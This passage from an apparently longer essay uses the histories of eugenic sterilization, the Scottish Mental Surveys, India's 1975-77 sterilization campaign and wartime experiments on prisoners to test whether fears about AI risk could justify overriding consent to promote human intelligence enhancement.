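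The Society's president, Bernard Mallet, called Fisher's estimate one of its chief weapons and asked him for a pamphlet that was "technical and rather difficult to understand", to show doctors that genetics was more complicated than they thought. Doctors who ran institutions were unimpressed. Frank Gill, who ran one in Lancashire, said that most inmates' parents were decent, self-supporting people whom no sterilization law would touch. The psychiatrist Alfred Tredgold estimated that about one in twenty patients had certified parents, so even compulsory sterilization could prevent only about 5% of cases. By October 1930 Fisher observed that most of the Society's sterilization committee were afraid to mention his figure, and the next edition of its pamphlet left it out. The House of Commons rejected the sterilization bill in July 1931.

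An official report of 1929 had added to the alarm by finding that the number of certified "defectives" had almost doubled in two decades. On the geneticists' own assumptions, heredity could not have caused this. Even if affected people had twice as many children as everyone else, the condition would have become only about 19% more common in a generation. More likely, officials were looking harder, because an act of 1913 had required local authorities to find such people.

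After the defeat, the Society kept its proposal but now justified it by arguing that poor people should have the same access to sterilization as rich people, who could pay for it privately. Some poor and disabled people did write to the Society asking for the operation, so this argument had some basis. But the change suggests that leading members were more committed to the policy than convinced that there was a crisis.

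### The German law and the killings

On 14 July 1933, about six months after Hitler became chancellor, his government passed the Law for the Prevention of Hereditarily Diseased Offspring. The government justified the law by claiming that healthy families were limiting themselves to one or two children while countless people it considered inferior reproduced without restraint. Doctors had to report patients who had any of several conditions, including schizophrenia, epilepsy, hereditary blindness or deafness, and "congenital feeble-mindedness", the most common ground for sterilization. Special courts, each with one judge and two doctors, decided who would be sterilized, and the police could bring people to the operation by force.

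German doctors sterilized about 400,000 people by 1945, nearly six times the American total over a much shorter period. Several thousand died from the operation, most of them women. BioEdge's *Buck v Bell, one of the Supreme Court's worst mistakes*, describes the German laws as modelled on American ones, and Hitler cited the American laws as a precedent.

Wartime sacrifice had also been used to argue for killing patients. In 1920 the lawyer Karl Binding and the psychiatrist Alfred Hoche called for doctors to be allowed to kill patients whose lives they considered worthless. Binding contrasted the young men who had died on the battlefields of the First World War with the care that institutions gave to people with severe intellectual disabilities. Holmes made a similar comparison seven years later, but to justify sterilization.

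In October 1939 Hitler signed a note authorizing doctors to kill patients they judged incurable. He backdated it to 1 September, the day the war began. Staff at six centres gassed about 70,000 people by August 1941, when Hitler stopped the gassing after protests, notably by the Catholic bishop Clemens von Galen. Hospitals went on killing patients by starvation and drugs. Historians estimate the total, including occupied countries, at about 200,000 to 300,000 deaths. The organizers spoke of freeing beds for wounded soldiers, and one of their statisticians calculated how much food and money the deaths had saved.

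The German case shows how far such reasoning can go, but not that alarm about heredity usually ends in murder, because Germany also had a dictatorship, a violent racial ideology and no independent press or courts. The American laws are closer to what critics of enhancement should worry about, because a democracy adopted them after public debate and its highest court upheld them.

### The Scottish Mental Surveys

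British eugenicists continued to predict that intelligence would fall, because children from large families scored lower on average than children from small ones. *Intelligence and Fertility*, an article from 1940, estimated that the average IQ would drop from 100 to 98.5 in one generation. It correctly calculated that such a drop would mean 20% fewer people with IQs of 130 or more, and warned that a continued fall would be "catastrophic".

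Scotland was almost the only country that could test the prediction. On 1 June 1932 its schools had given the same test, Moray House Test No. 12, to 87,498 children born in 1921, about 95% of those at school. The test consisted mainly of verbal reasoning questions, with some numerical and spatial problems, and had a maximum score of 76. Its designer, the Edinburgh professor Godfrey Thomson, had wanted to learn how well examinations selected pupils.

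The Scottish research council had a different purpose for the second survey, explaining that it repeated the test "in view of the presumed decline of national intelligence" (quoted in Deary, 2013, *An intelligent Scotland*). The Eugenics Society helped to pay for the survey. On 4 June 1947, schools gave the same test to 70,805 children born in 1936.

The average score rose from 34.5 in 1932 to 36.7 in 1947, according to Lothian Birth Cohorts' *The Scottish Mental Survey of 1947*. The standard deviation was about 16, so the rise was equivalent to about 2 IQ points. The 1940 forecast implied a fall of nearly one point over the same 15 years. The smaller group had about 70,000 children, so chance could not explain the difference.

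The result does not rule out a slight genetic decline, because better food, smaller families and longer schooling could have raised scores at the same time. Thomson suspected that children had become more used to such tests, and in 1949 he still thought it might be worth giving money to poor families with bright children. Psychologists later found similar rises in many countries, now known as the Flynn effect, and according to *Lead Poisoning and Intelligence* they have not agreed on the cause of the Scottish rise. But the alarm had been about a nation losing the ability to run itself, which depends on how well people can think, whatever the reason.

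Part of the error probably came from the way researchers counted families. Testing schoolchildren and asking how many siblings they have leaves out adults who had no children. In 1962 the American researchers Higgins, Reed and Reed showed that people with low scores were more often childless. Once they included the childless, the supposed link between low intelligence and high fertility disappeared in their sample.

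Thomson had believed in the decline and called the difference in birth rates the country's most important social problem, but he did not accept every measure that might counter it. In 1930 he said that everyone should get the best education they could enjoy, even if the highest intelligence were "slowly bred out of the race".

### Claims of decline today

Jonathan Anomaly, the communications director of the embryo-screening company Herasight, made a similar claim in a 2018 paper titled "Defending Eugenics". Mother Jones quotes his worry that successful, well-educated women were "substituting cats for kids", with bad effects on the gene pool. Malcolm Collins, who campaigns for higher birth rates, said on his podcast in 2024 that "the dumb ones" would make up more and more of the population and elect governments that got in the way of geniuses. *Stability and change in male fertility patterns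 by cognitive ability* (Bratsberg and Rogeberg, 2023) quotes an academic review warning of economic decline and "civil instability" if the trend continues.

Bratsberg and Rogeberg studied 953,692 Norwegian men born between 1950 and 1981, most of whom had taken an ability test when called up for military service. Men with high scores had children later but had more of them, largely because men with the lowest scores were often childless. If all children had inherited their fathers' scores, the average would have risen by about half an IQ point per generation. In *Cognitive ability and fertility amongst Swedish men*, which compared brothers, men in the lowest-scoring group had 0.58 fewer children than men of average ability, and men in the highest-scoring group had 0.14 more.

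Few women took the Norwegian test, and other studies report that women with higher scores tend to have fewer children, so the overall effect is uncertain. Norwegian scores have been falling among men born after about 1975. TheScienceBreaker's *Norwegian IQ scores are falling* reports that the fall also appears between brothers in the same family. Brothers have the same parents, so a change in which families have the most children cannot explain it.

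The evidence most favourable to Anomaly and Collins comes from Iceland, where researchers estimated that selection against genes linked to education could lower IQ by 0.3 points a decade. By 2051, when an enhanced cohort might start work, the loss would be about three-quarters of a point. A decline that slow leaves decades to measure and debate it, so it does not meet Walzer's condition that the danger be close.

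The AI argument requires none of these claims. The danger it describes comes from machines that companies are building, whereas believers in hereditary decline blamed people for having children, so the obvious remedy was to stop them. Benson-Tilsen wants more people of extraordinary ability, and his argument does not depend on how many children anyone else has, so it gives no reason to sterilize anybody.

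The argument from hereditary decline and the argument from AI risk both rest on the belief that society's survival depends on its most intelligent members, and some people make both. Collins told Mother Jones that the "synthetic component" of humanity was now pointing a gun at the organic one and telling it to prove its worth. For him, the supposed decline makes the danger from AI worse because it leaves fewer people intelligent enough to deal with AI. A defender of the AI argument can reject the claim of decline without weakening the AI argument.

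### The critics' argument

Sear and Townsend (2023), in *'Dysgenic fertility' is an ideological, not a scientific, concept*, object to how Bratsberg and Rogeberg framed their study, although the study undermines the fear of decline. They argue that eugenicists treat intelligence as a measure of a person's worth to society, and that anyone who accepts this will see a slight change in birth rates as a disaster and want to intervene, "even at the expense of violating human rights". Aylward and McGuire also note that eugenicists presented the poorest tenth of the population as a major existential threat.

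Others apply this history to embryo technology. Darnovsky and Hosman (2017) warned in *The Social and Political Dangers of Human Germline Interventions* that inherited genetic modification could bring "a new era of eugenics". The legal scholar Patricia Williams writes in *The DNA Dreams of the New Eugenics* that eugenic projects advance partly because people are convinced the harms are safely in the past. The historian Emily Merchant told UC Davis' *Echoes of Eugenics* that she was less worried about cleverer children than about the belief that inequality is mainly genetic. She said this belief would encourage parents to spend money on their own children's DNA instead of on improvements everybody shares.

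The argument against invoking an AI emergency is that eminent people were once sure that a catastrophe was coming and that it excused overriding other people's rights. They were wrong about the catastrophe, and the people harmed by the mistake had no say. Today's advocates of enhancement are also clever, confident and worried about the fate of humanity, and they also propose to change who is born. On this argument, we should therefore distrust them when they say that ordinary ethics must give way.

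Sear and Townsend go too far when they say that eugenics inevitably leads to human rights abuses. Britain had alarm about hereditary decline, scientists who shared it and a campaign for sterilization, but its parliament refused to pass a sterilization law. Still, a fairly high chance of such abuses would be reason enough for caution, even if they aren't inevitable.

### Two replies

Advocates reply that Morel and Goddard's false alarm about heredity does not prove that every alarm is false. In 1974 two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, warned that gases in refrigerators and spray cans could destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. Manufacturers accused them of exaggerating, but the chemists were right, and governments agreed in 1987 to phase the gases out.

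This is correct, but past errors still affect how much weight an expert's warning deserves. Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of predicted catastrophes are real and that leading experts endorse nine out of ten real ones. If they also endorse one in ten of the false ones, their endorsement raises the chance that a warning is true from 5% to about 32%. If they endorse half of the false ones, the chance rises only to about 9%. The support for eugenics among scientists and judges suggests that large numbers of experts sometimes endorse a false alarm, particularly when it concerns other people's failings. A 9% chance of extinction would still justify a great deal of effort, but not every proposed measure.

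The other reply is that the sterilization laws were wrong because they were coercive. A speaker in Astral Codex Ten's *Galton, Ehrlich, Buck* compares eugenics to a religion that has inspired both peaceful believers and terrorists, and says that forced sterilization was evil whatever we think of the idea behind it. A forum post entitled *Most people endorse some form of eugenics* likewise distinguishes coercive eugenics from a "libertarian" kind that relies on persuasion. On this view, a couple who choose among their own embryos have nothing in common with the officials who sterilized Carrie Buck.

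The reply succeeds for the supplementary claim, which leaves parents to decide for their own reasons. It is weaker for the overriding claim, because a claimed emergency is itself a reason to compel people. If everyone's survival depended on having enough gifted children and too few parents volunteered, the argument for leaving the choice to parents would have to outweigh the same stakes that had already outweighed the other objections. Holmes reasoned the same way when he appealed to the public welfare to justify compulsory sterilization. Benson-Tilsen's "motivational firewall" is meant to block this reasoning, but he can keep it only if he doesn't use the danger from AI to justify enhancement.

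Besides forcibly sterilizing Carrie Buck, officials wronged her by judging her worth with a test that could not measure it and by telling the public that families like hers were a burden. Companies that sell IQ predictions do not sterilize anyone, but they can still overstate what a test shows and encourage people to rank one another by it.

### How well people judge a crisis

The AI argument does not repeat all of the eugenicists' errors. The eugenicists mistook a bad condition for a worsening one, since the figures on rejected recruits and certified patients showed no trend. AI researchers do have trends, because they give successive systems the same tests and the scores have risen quickly. But they have no measurement of the danger itself, which is why informed estimates of it differ so widely.

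The fear of decline also flattered the people who spread it. *The outstanding scientist, R.A. Fisher* quotes a talk in which Fisher complained that the "most valuable classes" had the lowest birth rate, and his audience could assume that he meant them. The warning that AI may be dangerous is less flattering, since some of the people who give it are building the systems. The claim that only more intelligent people can save humanity is more flattering, because the people making it are highly intelligent themselves. The history therefore gives more reason to doubt intelligence enhancement as a remedy than to doubt the danger from AI.

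Campaigners for sterilization never had good evidence that their remedy would work. Punnett published his calculation ten years before *Buck v. Bell*, and Tredgold reached a similar conclusion from experience with his patients. The critics who turned out to be right had done the arithmetic on the proposal or knew the people it concerned. The corresponding checks for enhancement are how large the gain would be, when the children could start work, and how likely they would be to choose AI safety work and succeed at it. On present evidence the first two are unfavourable and the third is unknown.

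The eugenicists would have lost almost nothing by waiting. Even the 1940 forecast implied that postponing Virginia's programme until the Scottish results were published in 1949 would have meant a loss of little more than one IQ point. Advocates of enhancement can fairly say that delay might do much more harm in their case, provided that enhanced children could grow up in time to help with the risk from AI.

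## India's sterilization campaign of 1975 to 1977

India's government acted on a population forecast that came true, unlike the predicted fall in British intelligence, which researchers tested for and did not find. In April 1976 the health minister, Karan Singh, said that India had passed 600 million people and might have a billion by the end of the century. Over the next twelve months officials reported more than eight million sterilizations, mostly of men, and obtained many of them by threats or force.

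### The forecast and the claim that time had run out

Singh was announcing a National Population Policy, whose text is in NPTEL's *Population Policy Statement by Dr. Karan Singh*. He said "a population explosion of crisis dimensions" had diluted two decades of economic progress. The problem was partly real. India's economy had been growing by about 3.3% a year and its population by about 2%, so more than half of the economic growth only kept pace with population growth.

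Foreign lenders and donors had been warning about population growth for years. In 1969 Robert McNamara, the president of the World Bank, compared population pressure to the threat of nuclear war and predicted disastrous famines, Dawn reported. *The Prehistory of Turkman Gate*, by the historian Gyan Prakash, quotes a 1970 Ford Foundation report suggesting that the problem might be urgent enough to warrant compulsory sterilization. The foundation, an American charity, advised the Indian government. Asoka Mehta, India's planning minister in the late 1960s, called population growth "the enemy at the gate" and said that in a war "some will get hurt".

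The weak point was the claim that India had no time to wait for development. In 1974 Karan Singh had told a United Nations conference that development was the best contraceptive. By 1976 he held that waiting for education and economic growth to lower the birth rate was "not a practical solution". Yet he also said that fertility dropped "almost automatically" wherever more women learned to read. The southern state of Kerala was evidence for this. According to the World Bank economist Ravi Gulhati in *India's Population Policy* (1977), its female literacy was 2.8 times the national average and its fertility was a fifth lower.

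India was not close to famine in 1976 either. The World Bank's *Travel briefs, India 01* (1976), prepared for McNamara's visit that November, describes a reserve of 17 million tons of grain, probably the most comfortable since the early years of independence. It also lists the new policy's provisions, including the freedom of individual states to promote compulsory sterilization, and calls the government's greater interest in population "an encouraging sign".

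### Payments and quotas before 1975

India's family planning programme began in the early 1950s with clinics that offered contraception to people who asked for it. From 1966 the central government gave the states 30 rupees for every vasectomy, to divide among the patient, the staff and the "motivator" who had brought him in. Payments to patients later rose to about 100 rupees in some states. Earlier surveys had found rural households living on 11 rupees or less per person a month, and Gulhati thought the payments had become too large to count as compensation for lost wages.

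When famine struck the state of Bihar in 1966 and 1967, about 100,000 people there accepted sterilization or a contraceptive coil, and twice as many did so the following year. Most chose sterilization, which paid more. The political scientist Marika Vicziany, whose work Prakash cites, concludes that the programme was already coercive, because people agreed for the money and not of their own free will. The money may have left starving families better off, but because they needed it, their agreement was not good evidence that they wanted no more children.

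Quotas did further damage. The government set a target for the national birth rate, calculated how many operations were needed to reach it, and divided the total among states, districts, health centres and individual workers. Workers who missed their quotas could lose their salaries or their jobs. Gulhati reports that workers responded by telling villagers how to get the operation but not what its side effects were.

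Because their quotas counted operations, workers also recruited the easiest patients, even if these operations prevented few births. In a 1968–69 survey of seven districts in Uttar Pradesh, India's most populous state, 62% of the men who had undergone vasectomies had wives aged 38 or over, at least five children, or both. In another district, official records listed 14% of the men as over 50, but investigators found that 49% were.

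### From pressure to force

On 25 June 1975, after a court had convicted her of electoral malpractice, Prime Minister Indira Gandhi declared a national Emergency. Her government jailed opponents without trial, censored the press and suspended civil liberties. Her son Sanjay, who held no government post, championed sterilization and toured the districts pressing officials for results.

The policy of April 1976 tied 8% of central aid for state development plans to performance in family planning. The heads of state governments competed to raise their targets, and district officers and police commissioners could win gold medals for meeting them. *Coercive Policies and the Persistence of Violence* (Singh and Vincent, 2026) reports that state governments withheld pay and promotions from employees, including schoolteachers, until they were sterilized or brought in their quota of other people. It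 also reports that officials demanded a sterilization certificate before they would provide housing, irrigation, ration cards or treatment in public hospitals.

Gulhati explains that this was so effective because the Indian state was the employer, creditor or landlord of a vast number of people, and also issued the licences and permits they needed. A man could refuse the operation only by giving up something his family depended on. One man who kept his government job told the anthropologist Emma Tarlo, "I agreed to it because I had to save my job". According to The Luminary, a postgraduate magazine at Lancaster University, what struck Tarlo most about many people's accounts was that they never mentioned whether they had wanted more children.

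In some places the police took over. Historians whom Singh and Vincent cite describe officers using weapons and tear gas and forcibly taking men of all ages, some physically incapacitated, to the camps.

No state had a compulsory sterilization law in force during the campaign. Karan Singh had ruled out a national law "at least for the time being" because India lacked the hospitals and administrators to carry it out, but he had left the states free to pass their own. Maharashtra passed one in August 1976, but it never received the president's assent. The patients had therefore consented on paper. Gulhati observed that the distinction between "civilized pressure" and coercion made no practical difference when citizens had little hope of challenging an official in court.

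### The figures and the Shah Commission

In May 1977, the government that had replaced Indira Gandhi's appointed J. C. Shah, a retired chief justice, to investigate abuses under the Emergency, including the use of force in family planning. The Ministry of Home Affairs' *Data on Sterilization* (2025) reproduces the Shah Commission's figures for each state. The table shows some of these figures, for years running from April to March.

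| | Sterilizations, 1975–76 | Central target, 1976–77 | Sterilizations, 1976–77 | Share of target reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andhra Pradesh | 165,163 | 400,000 | 741,713 | 185% |
| Bihar | 165,531 | 300,000 | 680,000 | 227% |
| Delhi | 22,510 | 29,000 | 138,517 | 478% |
| Haryana | 57,942 | 52,000 | 222,000 | 427% |
| Kerala | 156,622 | 222,500 | 206,600 | 93% |
| Madhya Pradesh | 112,000 | 267,500 | 1,001,000 | 374% |
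| Uttar Pradesh | 128,000 | 400,000 | 837,000 | 209% |
| All India | 2,624,755 | 4,255,500 | 8,132,209 | 191% |

The central government set a target of about 4.3 million sterilizations. Officials carried out nearly twice as many, because state leaders had set higher targets and were competing with one another. In September 1976 alone, India recorded over 1.7 million sterilizations, as many as in an average year of the previous decade, according to Aiyar (2025).

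Some of these operations may never have taken place, since officials had strong reasons to inflate their figures, and Gulhati doubted the totals at the time. Singh and Vincent compared several sets of records and concluded that exaggeration was limited. Their own total is slightly higher, at 8.3 million, including 6.2 million vasectomies.

The commission received 548 complaints that unmarried people had been sterilized and reports of 1,774 deaths linked to the operations. That is about one death for every 6,000 operations over the two years, not counting unreported deaths. In August 2025 a member of parliament asked the government whether its records separated voluntary sterilizations from coerced ones and whether the victims had received compensation. The ministry gave the totals but answered neither question.

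### The 1977 election

Censorship hid the strength of public anger until Indira Gandhi relaxed the Emergency and called an election for March 1977. The government then hurriedly withdrew many of the measures. According to *1977 Indian general election*, her Congress party lost 198 seats, its share of the vote fell to 34.5%, and she lost her own constituency. Lawrence Malkin, in *The Issue that Inflamed India*, reported for TIME that sterilization had cost her the election "above everything else".

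The voting pattern only partly supports him. IndiaSpend's *90% of Hindi Voters Sealed Indira Gandhi's Fate* attributes about 90% of the swing against Congress to Uttar Pradesh, Bihar and Rajasthan. Sterilizations in those three states had risen between fourfold and sevenfold in a year. But they also rose more than fourfold in Andhra Pradesh and Karnataka, and Scroll.in reports that Congress increased its vote share across the four southern states. The campaign may have been more brutal in the north, which the sterilization totals don't measure, or northern voters may have had additional grievances.

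### Indian fertility without compulsion

The new government rejected compulsion and renamed the programme "family welfare". The campaign had discredited the voluntary work of the previous 25 years. For decades afterwards political leaders mostly avoided the subject, which partly explains why fertility fell slowly, according to *From Anxiety to Unconcern on Population*. Even so, rural women had an average of about 5.7 children in the early 1970s, and by 2016 the average for all Indian women was about 2.4. The Gulf News opinion article *A population control policy stuck in the past* attributes the decline mainly to social and economic progress, which Karan Singh had thought too slow to wait for.

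The campaign may have done very little to reduce fertility. Singh and Vincent compared districts where sterilizations rose steeply with districts where they rose less, and found no evidence that fertility fell further where sterilizations rose more. Their method would miss an effect that was the same everywhere. But eight million operations reached only about 8% of India's 104 million couples of childbearing age, and if officials again filled their quotas with older fathers, many of the sterilized couples would have had no more children anyway.

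The same study found that murders rose by 17% and reported rapes by 33% in the harder-hit districts relative to the others, and that the difference lasted for decades. Singh and Vincent suggest that humiliation and trauma were responsible. The government did not choose districts at random, so something else about those places could explain part of the increase, although murder and rape rates had not been diverging before 1976.

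Payments and mass camps continued after compulsion ended, and the burden shifted to women, who now undergo 93% of sterilizations, according to the Rainforest Journalism Fund. In November 2014, one surgeon operated on 83 women at a government camp in the state of Chhattisgarh. Each woman received about 1,400 rupees, and 13 of them died. An official inquiry blamed medical negligence, as The BMJ reported in *Medical negligence and substandard drugs caused deaths in Indian sterilisation programme* (2015).

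The haste of the 1976 policy made it harder to run a better voluntary programme. A defender of the policy could point out that India now has more than 1.4 billion people, and that a faster fall in fertility would have spared many families from poverty, but that is a good argument for the voluntary programme.

### What an AI programme would need to resemble it

India's government sought to reduce births rather than raise intelligence. Rebecca Jane Williams, in *Storming the Citadels of Poverty*, argues from the Shah Commission's archive that officials saw family planning as a technical fix for poverty. Ideas about heredity, of the kind behind the American and German sterilization laws, played some part. A planning committee of the Congress party had warned in 1940 of the "gradual predominance of inferior social strata". The historians Christophe Jaffrelot and Pratinav Anil, cited in Hindustan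 Times' *The Emergency and Politics of the Body*, find elements of eugenics in the campaign's focus on minorities and lower castes. But the official case did not depend on these ideas, and its central forecast was sound. Evidence that the danger from AI is real would therefore not show that an enhancement programme justified by that danger would respect consent.

The parallel would hold if a government set a target for enhanced births, made the pay of officials or clinics depend on reaching it, and let them withhold necessities from parents. Courts and newspapers would also have to be too weak to stop them. No government appears to have such a programme, but the emergency argument already rests on the same claim as the Indian case, that slower remedies will not work in time.

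A plan to raise alignment researchers would naturally lead to a numerical target. If one enhanced adult in a hundred chose that work, a government that wanted 1,000 researchers would need 100,000 births. Officials could count births or screened embryos at once, but they would have to wait 20 years to count researchers. They might fill the quota with embryos selected for a gain of two or three IQ points. That would do little to reduce the risk from AI, just as vasectomies on men of 55 did little to lower India's birth rate.

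Physical force would be harder to use for embryo selection than for sterilization. A surgeon can perform a vasectomy in fifteen minutes, but IVF requires weeks of a woman's cooperation, followed by pregnancy and years of bringing up the child. Pressure would more probably come through jobs, housing and public services, as it did in India before the police became involved, and it would fall mainly on women. A subsidy for embryo selection would not pressure a couple who could easily do without the money, but it could pressure people who needed money as badly as the poor of Bihar did in 1967.

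## Medical experiments in the Second World War

Indian officials could point to consent forms signed by people who could not realistically refuse. American doctors relied on similar forms during the Second World War, when they infected prisoners with malaria to test drugs for the troops. The emergency was real, and the research helped show which drugs worked. The case therefore shows what can go wrong even when the appeal to an emergency is sound.

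### Malaria at Stateville

*Making Willing Bodies* (Harcourt, 2011) quotes an estimate that malaria cost American forces about eight million days of service between 1942 and 1945. One form, vivax malaria, can return months after a patient seems to have recovered, because some parasites survive in the liver. The usual drugs stopped an attack but did not prevent relapses. Doctors had failed to infect monkeys with vivax, so they wanted human subjects.

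In 1944 doctors from the University of Chicago opened a research unit in the hospital of Stateville, an Illinois state prison. *Procedures Used at Stateville Penitentiary for the Testing of Potential Antimalarial Agents* (Alving, Craige and colleagues, 1948) reports that about 500 inmates volunteered. The doctors chose healthy white men, mostly aged 21 to 40, with at least 18 months left to serve. They excluded black prisoners in case those men had some immunity to malaria.

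Ten infected mosquitoes bit each man. To test whether a drug prevented malaria, the doctors gave it from the day before the bites until six days after, and left at least one man in each group untreated for comparison. To test whether a drug cured malaria, they waited until a man had a fever and had shown parasites in his blood for two days, treated him for about two weeks, and watched for a relapse. Nathan Leopold, a convicted murderer who worked on the project as a technician and subject, recalled that untreated men had to run a temperature of at least 102°F (39°C) for five days before they got any drug. Nearly all of them reached 106°F (41°C).

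Alf Alving, who led the research, told the prisoners that malaria was the biggest medical problem of the war in the Pacific. Another doctor, Ernest Beutler, remembered explaining the plan to eight or ten men at a time, asking for questions and handing out forms, while a guard witnessed the signatures. The men who signed accepted all the risks and released the university and the state from responsibility. Nobody could have told them exactly what the risks were, because the tests were partly meant to discover the side effects of new drugs.

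The men received payments, typically $25 to $100 for a trial, and could hope for an earlier release. Newspapers reported that they had volunteered without any promise of reward. But in 1947 the governor announced special consideration for the 445 men who had taken part during the war, and his successor paroled 317 of them or shortened their sentences. Harcourt cites a newspaper report that the usual reduction was two years. Beutler said the doctors had no reason to coerce anyone, because more men wanted to take part than they could use. But the number of volunteers shows only that the offer was attractive, and a small chance of early release is very attractive to a man serving a long sentence.

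*The prisoner as model organism* (Comfort, 2009), however, describes inmates who took an active part as the project's secretaries and technicians. Some of them recorded the results and gave other prisoners the infected bites and the drugs, so they probably understood the experiments better than most research subjects do.

Patients at Manteno State Hospital, a psychiatric institution in Illinois, had much less say than the prisoners in whether they took part. The doctors kept their strain of malaria alive by injecting infected blood from one psychotic patient into another. Alving and colleagues describe in detail how they selected the prisoners but do not mention whether the patients or their families agreed.

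By the time they wrote their account, the researchers had tested 30 new compounds and measured how well the older drugs worked. After the war the Stateville unit tested primaquine, which kills the parasites in the liver and which doctors still prescribe. From 1950 the researchers gave large doses of it to black prisoners, whom they paid less than the white ones, to find out why the drug made some people very ill. According to the University of Utah's *A new look at the Stateville prison malaria experiments*, primaquine destroyed red blood cells in up to 10% of the black subjects. In 1956 the researchers traced the reaction to the lack of an enzyme, which helped start the modern practice of testing patients' genes before giving them certain drugs. The blog Prison Culture (2012) quotes Comfort as saying that nobody did a long-term study of the Stateville prisoners' health.

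### Consent and military need

The Stateville contract came through the Committee on Medical Research, which directed American medical research during the war. The committee had discussed consent in October 1942, when a researcher proposed infecting prisoners with gonorrhoea to test ways of preventing it. *"Ethically Impossible" STD Research in Guatemala from 1946 to 1948*, the 2011 report of a US presidential commission, reconstructs the discussion from the committee's records.

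Joseph Moore, who advised the committee on venereal disease, expected 350,000 new cases in the armed forces each year and the loss of seven million days of service, which he compared to losing two armoured divisions or ten aircraft carriers for a year. The committee's chairman, A. N. Richards, replied that experiments on people were necessary, but that researchers should use only volunteers, explain the risks to them fully and get a signed statement. The heads of the army, navy and public health medical services also insisted on volunteers. The researchers drafted a form that described the procedure in slang as well as medical terms and warned that the treatment might fail. Prisoners also had to give up any claim for damages, so the statement protected the researchers too.

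These officials treated military need as a reason to do the experiment, but not to do it without consent. They were less careful about consent when the subjects could not easily refuse. The committee paid for tests of dysentery vaccines on orphans and on people in institutions for the intellectually disabled. In another federally funded study, which Medical Xpress (2011) lists among past abuses, researchers gave an experimental flu vaccine to patients at a Michigan asylum and later exposed them to flu.

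The historian David Rothman's *Strangers at the Bedside* attributes the difference to officials' fear of a public outcry over a study that gave men a sexually transmitted disease. Otherwise, officials thought of research as they thought of the draft, and nobody asked a soldier's permission before ordering him to attack a hill. Justice Holmes had made the same comparison to justify sterilizing Carrie Buck. But governments conscript soldiers under a law that in principle applies to every fit young man, and no law drafted orphans for research.

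### The necessity defence at Nuremberg

German doctors experimented on concentration camp prisoners without their consent, and many died. The largest series of experiments was on infectious diseases. Historians have confirmed 1,091 victims of the malaria research at Dachau alone, according to *The victims of unethical human experiments and coerced research under National Socialism*. From December 1946 to August 1947, a court of American judges at Nuremberg tried 23 people, most of them doctors, for these experiments and for the killing of disabled patients.

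Several defendants cited the war in their defence. The Nuremberg Trials Project's *Transcript for NMT 1* records the final statement of Wilhelm Beiglboeck, who had made prisoners go without fresh water to test ways of making seawater drinkable. He asked the judges to remember that he had acted "during the bitter days of a most horrible war" and in a country without individual freedom. He also said the experiments were meant to save lives. The lawyer for Siegfried Ruff, who had worked on the effects of high altitude on aircrews, called Ruff's experiments "absolutely necessary for Germany at war", according to a Nuremberg Trials Project transcript.

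Gerhard Rose, an expert on tropical diseases, focused on what other countries had done. He said that every government fighting an epidemic needed to experiment on people, and mentioned an American who had tested plague vaccine in the Philippines. He also told the judges to read the consent forms from the American malaria studies and ask whether a prisoner of average education could have judged the danger from them. He argued that most "volunteers" agreed out of ignorance, poverty or distress, and that a state that wanted such experiments should openly impose them on criminals and take responsibility for doing so.

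Rose was partly right about consent in prison. But if the Stateville consent forms were worth little, that was a reason for the Americans to stop, and it did not excuse experiments on people who had never been asked. Most concentration camp prisoners were also not criminals.

The prosecution nevertheless tried to show that the American studies were blameless. Its medical expert, Andrew Ivy, persuaded the governor of Illinois to appoint a committee on prison research, with Ivy as chairman. Harkness (1996) found in *Nuremberg and the Issue of Wartime Experiments on US Prisoners* that Ivy then testified on the committee's authority that the prison research was ethically ideal, although the committee had never met. A leading American medical journal later published the committee's report, which researchers used to defend further experiments on prisoners.

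The court convicted 16 of the defendants, including Rose and Beiglboeck, and sentenced seven to death. It acquitted Ruff for lack of proof. The judges accepted that some experiments on people are justified because they benefit society in ways that nothing else can. They then listed ten conditions that such experiments must meet, now known as the Nuremberg Code, and found that the experiments in the camps had broken them. They made no exception for wartime. According to a document from Washington Courts, the judges never mentioned the list in their findings against individual defendants, so its later influence came more from doctors and lawyers who adopted it than from the verdicts.

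### The Nuremberg Code

The Code begins by making the voluntary consent of the subject "absolutely essential". Subjects must be legally able to consent, free from force, deceit and any other pressure, and aware of the experiment's purpose, length, methods and dangers. They may leave once they feel unable to go on.

Other rules limit the risk even when the subject has consented. Researchers must first learn what they can from animals, avoid unnecessary suffering, and stop if they begin to expect injury or death. They may not begin an experiment that they expect to kill or disable someone, "except, perhaps," when the doctors are also subjects. The risk must never exceed the humanitarian importance of the problem.

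Advocates of the emergency argument could accept this last rule, because it allows greater risk when the problem is more important, and few problems are more important than human extinction. But an experiment has to meet all ten conditions, including consent, so an important purpose can justify a larger risk only to adults who have agreed to take part.

Read literally, the Nuremberg Code would forbid all research on young children, including research that sick children need. The World Medical Association's Declaration of Helsinki (1964) therefore allowed parents or guardians to consent for people who could not consent themselves. According to *Prisoners as Research Subjects*, an early draft of the declaration would also have banned experiments on prisoners, but the association dropped the ban, reportedly under American pressure.

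### Research after 1945

Rothman argues that the wartime attitude outlasted the war. Before the war, most experimenters were individual doctors who tried remedies on their own patients, relatives or neighbours. The war made research a large, publicly funded enterprise in which strangers took risks for the benefit of others. When the war ended, the money and methods remained, and researchers described the fight against disease as another war. The government closed its wartime research office in 1947, but the Public Health Service had already taken over many of the medical contracts.

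The clearest evidence comes from some of the people who had discussed consent in 1942. The gonorrhoea researchers gave up their Indiana prison study in 1944 because they could not infect the men reliably. In 1946 one of them, John Cutler, began similar work in Guatemala, and Moore chaired the panel that approved it. By the end of 1948 Cutler's team had exposed 1,308 prisoners, soldiers and psychiatric patients to sexually transmitted diseases without their consent. The records show treatment for only 678. In *"Ethically Impossible"*, the commission concluded that the researchers knew the rules they were breaking, partly because they had followed them in Indiana.

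Other studies continued after the war. According to the Simons Center (2026), American researchers infected more than 3,700 people with hepatitis between 1942 and 1972, including prisoners and disabled children. The Stateville project lasted until 1974.

In 1966 Henry Beecher, an anaesthetist at Harvard, published a list of 22 studies in which researchers had endangered people who had not been told of the risks or had not agreed to them. According to Proto (2011), some researchers withheld treatment from soldiers with rheumatic fever, and others took extensive X-rays of newborn babies. In another study, researchers injected live cancer cells into hospital patients. Rothman thought Beecher's most important conclusion was that such studies "represented the mainstream of science". Beecher had changed his mind since the 1950s. According to BioEdge (2026), he opposed applying the Nuremberg Code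 to American research in 1959, and earlier in that decade he gave people hallucinogens without their consent in projects that the army paid for.

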